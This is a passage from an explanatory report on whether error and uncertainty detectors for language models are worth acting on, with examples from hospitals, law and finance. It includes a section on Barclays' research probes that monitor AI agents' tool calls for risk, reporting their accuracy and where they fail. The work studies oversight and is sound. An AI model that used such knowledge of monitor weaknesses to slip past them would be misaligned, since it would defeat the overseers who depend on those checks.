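| Correct answers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms (14%) are real, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If 20% of the answers were wrong, as on many benchmarks, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The chance of error is 14% for a flagged answer and 0.45% for an unflagged one. By the threshold rule, the detector is worth following only if $r/C$ lies between those two figures, that is, if an error costs between about 7 and 221 times as much as a review. The next table gives total costs as multiples of the cost of one review, assuming that reviewers catch every error in the answers they check.

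| Cost of one error | Release everything | Review only the alarms | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 1,000 | 1,340 | 10,000 |
| 50 reviews | 10,000 | 3,140 | 10,000 |
| 500 reviews | 100,000 | 21,140 | 10,000 |

When a check costs £3 and an error costs £3,000, the hospital should review every answer, even though its detector is fairly good. Skipping reviews would save money only if the detector could pick out a group of answers with an error rate below 0.1%, which is much harder than flagging the worst ones.

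### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past answers that have been checked for correctness to turn almost any score into a limit on the error rate, even if the score isn't a calibrated probability.

The standard version produces a set of possible answers. A hospital takes $n$ past multiple-choice questions about doses and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. It then finds

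$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest score}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of misses it will tolerate. For a new question, the set contains every option whose own score is at most $\hat{q}$. With 99 past questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the paracetamol example it would contain only "4", at 0.82. If "4" had 0.50 and "3" had 0.40, it would contain both, and the software could send the question to a pharmacist.

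The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger.

For free text, a related method called conformal risk control sets the threshold on a doubt score. The hospital picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

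$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers released out of } n \text{ past answers}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 past answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may release at most nine wrong ones. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 past answers, and with exactly 999, the threshold may release no wrong ones.

Both guarantees are averages over all questions. If adults ask 90% of the questions and children ask the rest, a 90% coverage guarantee can be met with 95% coverage for adults and 45% for children. A 1% limit on errors is also a share of all questions, so if the software releases only a tenth of its answers, up to 10% of the released answers could be wrong.

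The guarantee fails when new questions differ systematically from the old ones, for example after drug guidelines, the model or the prompt change. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which lists conformal prediction among its uncertainty measures, found that most models became more uncertain on medical questions when the prompt explicitly allowed them to abstain. A hospital that adds this option should therefore recompute its thresholds.

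### Adding a score for the stakes

So far we have treated every error as equally serious, but a general assistant gets questions about both films and overdoses. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate conversations that could lead to significant harm from those that could not. These probes do not measure uncertainty, which does not always rise with the stakes. For example, a model can be certain and right about a fatal dose but unsure about a film.

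The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test conversations, which came from six other datasets, including medical records and mental-health discussions. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of medium-sized language models that read the text, and they used roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly.

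With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. In a service where 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, that probe would find 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test data, so performance in use could be worse. Single words caused some of the errors. For example, the probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

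An operator could use the stakes score to set the threshold for the doubt score. Let $s$ be the probability that a conversation is high-stakes, and let an error cost $C_H$ if it is and $C_L$ if it isn't. A review then pays when

$$p > \frac{r}{s\,C_H + (1-s)\,C_L}$$

Suppose a high-stakes error costs as much as 200 reviews and a low-stakes error as much as 4:

| Probability of high stakes | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
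|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.55% |

McKenzie and colleagues did not test this combination. Their probes were imperfectly calibrated, and half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so an operator would first have to recalibrate the scores on its own traffic. The formula also assumes that $p$ is accurate at every level of stakes. A stakes score would be most useful for a general chatbot and would add little to a dosing assistant, because nearly every question a dosing assistant gets is high-stakes.

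### Tests on medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* tested linear probes on about 21,000 answers from each of four open-weight models. The questions came from two sets of medical exams and two sets based on research papers. The table compares the AUROC for the full set of questions with the results on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions.

| Model | All questions together | MedQA alone | Trained on the other exam set, tested on MedQA |
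|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The main results for the three medical models seem to depend largely on differences between the datasets, as some detectors' scores did on RAGTruth. Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in one research set. Llama's probe did much better on MedQA alone and is the most useful of the four for judging what a hospital might expect.

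Llama got 21% of the questions wrong. To catch 90% of those errors, the probe had to flag about 45% of all answers, and 41% of the flagged answers were wrong. If Llama got only 2% of questions wrong, and the probe still caught 90% of the errors and flagged the same share of correct answers, about 5% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

In the same study, changing the neurons most associated with errors did not reliably make the answers more accurate, so the results don't support using this method to correct doubtful answers automatically instead of sending them to a person. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit over the controls, although some of the tests had too few errors to detect one.

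Steering a model towards abstaining can also make it withhold correct answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), confident errors started to turn into abstentions only when the steering was strong enough to affect correct answers too. At one strength, a Llama model's abstentions rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and by 33 on correct answers.

Asking a model how sure it is can miss nearly all of its errors in medicine. On 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o gave high confidence scores (8 or more) to 67 of its 71 wrong answers, so withholding answers scored below 8 would have stopped only four errors. Measuring agreement among repeated answers can also overstate confidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used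 this method and found that even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

### Tests on hospital records

Patients' records, unlike exam questions, often lack the facts needed for an answer. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients at a US hospital into text. They then had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B estimate the probability of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing the patients' charts.

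Token probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.50 and stated percentages had 0.51, so neither did better than guessing. The token probabilities ranged only from 0.323 to 0.337 across patients. A classifier trained on the models' last hidden states did better, and for sepsis it nearly matched a classifier trained directly on the patients' data. Across the three diagnoses, the classifier trained on patients' data still did best.

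This experiment measured how well each method predicted a disease, not the model's errors. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because their classifier learned from labelled patients while the other two methods had no training. The experiment does show that a hospital can't treat the probability of the word "Yes" as the patient's chance of having sepsis. If the hospital already has structured data and diagnoses, an ordinary classifier may be the better tool.

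Models also often fail to recognise when a record doesn't support a definite diagnosis. On notes from the MIMIC hospital database, the best unmodified model in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the task raised accuracy to between 59% and 66%, depending on the model. Even at that accuracy, a clinician would still have to check for missing evidence.

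Uncertainty scores can work well on narrow clerical tasks. Radiotherapy departments give different names to the same organs, and *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models* tested models that convert these to standard names. Flagging every name on which DeepSeek R1's repeated answers disagreed caught 73% of the errors with essentially no false alarms. Errors correlated more strongly with disagreement (0.70) than with the model's stated confidence (0.39). A standard name is either right or wrong, and a wrong one is easy to correct, so this task is a more suitable place to start than open-ended diagnosis.

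### Extracting facts from documents

Hospitals, insurers and banks also use models to extract facts from documents. A prototype for insurance claims in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) filters out extractions with confidence below 0.7 by default and flags problems for reviewers. If the scores were calibrated and every filtered extraction went to a person, this cutoff would make sense when an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. That ratio may suit a claimant's postcode but not a payment amount, so an insurer should set the threshold separately for each field. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) scores each field using token probabilities and evidence from the scanned page, then sends it to automatic processing or a person.

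A model's confidence can be well calibrated for the facts it extracts even when those facts are too few to support a decision. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), models read clinical text and marked findings as present or absent. The calibration error was 1.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence and 4.8 points for Qwen3.5 9B's token probabilities, and recalibration reduced both to 0.2. But on 125 real case reports, the facts that Haiku extracted were enough to determine a patient's HEART score, which estimates risk from chest pain, in only 13% of cases. Treating every missing fact as normal gave the correct risk category in 22%. A system that calculates risk scores should therefore withhold the result when a required fact is missing, however confident the model is about the facts it found.

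In law, some parts of an answer take longer to check than others. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) reports that models invented or misstated facts in 58% to 88% of their answers to questions about US court cases, and couldn't always predict when they were doing so. The models tested are now old, but the threshold rule still applies. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute and a false citation can lead to court sanctions, so a lawyer should look up every case cited. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer, so a doubt score could help the lawyer decide which cases to read first.

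### Barclays' experiments in finance

Two researchers at Barclays, a British bank, have published the most detailed financial examples of turning internal signals into actions. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used sparse autoencoder features from Google's small Gemma 2B model. They selected features that respond to financial language and calculated their share of all feature activity:

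$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{activity of the selected financial features}}{\text{activity of all features}}$$

If the share fell below 20%, the software retrieved financial documents and the model answered again. The researchers demonstrated this with one question, about the deadline for filing a form with the US financial regulator, and reported no error rate. The first answer already gave the usual deadline of four business days, and the second added exceptions and a source.

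The method is also probably a poor measure of uncertainty. Financial features indicate what the text is about, so a confident, wrong answer full of financial terms could pass the threshold. An off-topic answer would be more likely to trigger retrieval. A bank would need to test whether the share is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

Their later work monitors AI agents just before they act. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a second paper with the same main title, appears to describe the two probes from the *Rogue AI agents* post. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other estimates the risk of the tool call.

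The first probe is more relevant to errors, because a model that answers from memory when it should look up a share price may give an old figure. On recorded tasks, gpt-oss-20b failed to call a tool in 34% of steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these failures. In its main test, the probe wrongly signalled a need for a tool in 23% of steps that required none.

The risk probes were 90% accurate for gpt-oss-20b and 89% accurate for Gemma 3 27B, barely better than the 89% and 87% that a rule labelling every call low-risk would have scored. But the probes identified about 70% of the high-risk calls, all of which that rule would have missed. The probes were less reliable on a new benchmark. In one simulated trading session, the probe rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up information.

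Tatsat and Shater tested the monitor on recorded tasks and a benchmark, and report no live use. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, an October news article, likewise calls the system a "research setup". Tatsat and Shater propose that a bank could use the scores to allow, review or block an action, but they did not measure whether this prevented losses. The scores can also show that a tool call looks wrong without showing what the software should do instead. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) makes this criticism of the Barclays monitor and similar work, which it calls "strictly diagnostic".

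### How people respond to warnings

The calculations so far assume that people read the alarms. Hospitals have decades of experience with software that warns about drug interactions and allergies. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alerts often didn't matter for the patient, but clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the ones that do matter. If staff ignored half of the 1,140 alarms at random, the detector would lead them to only about 80 of the 200 errors.

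The absence of an alarm also affects people. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system. Correct alerts helped the students catch errors, but when the software failed to give an alert it should have given, they missed more errors than they did without the alert system.

A useful detector could do harm if reviewers check unflagged answers less carefully. Suppose a pharmacist reads all 10,000 of a model's answers and catches 90% of the 200 errors, missing 20. The hospital then adds a detector that flags 160 of the errors. The pharmacist still catches 90% of those but, reassured by the lack of an alarm, catches only half of the other 40. The pharmacist now misses 16 flagged errors and 20 unflagged ones, for a total of 36.

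The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This was a single experiment with members of the public, so nurses who see hundreds of such warnings might respond differently.

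A hospital can measure these effects before it relies on a detector. It can run the detector without showing staff the scores, to learn how many alarms there would be and how many would be correct. It can then show the alarms to some staff in a simulation with planted errors, including some that the detector misses, and compare their results with those of staff who see no alarms. This would give the hospital its own values for $h$ and $k$, which a benchmark of the detector alone cannot provide.
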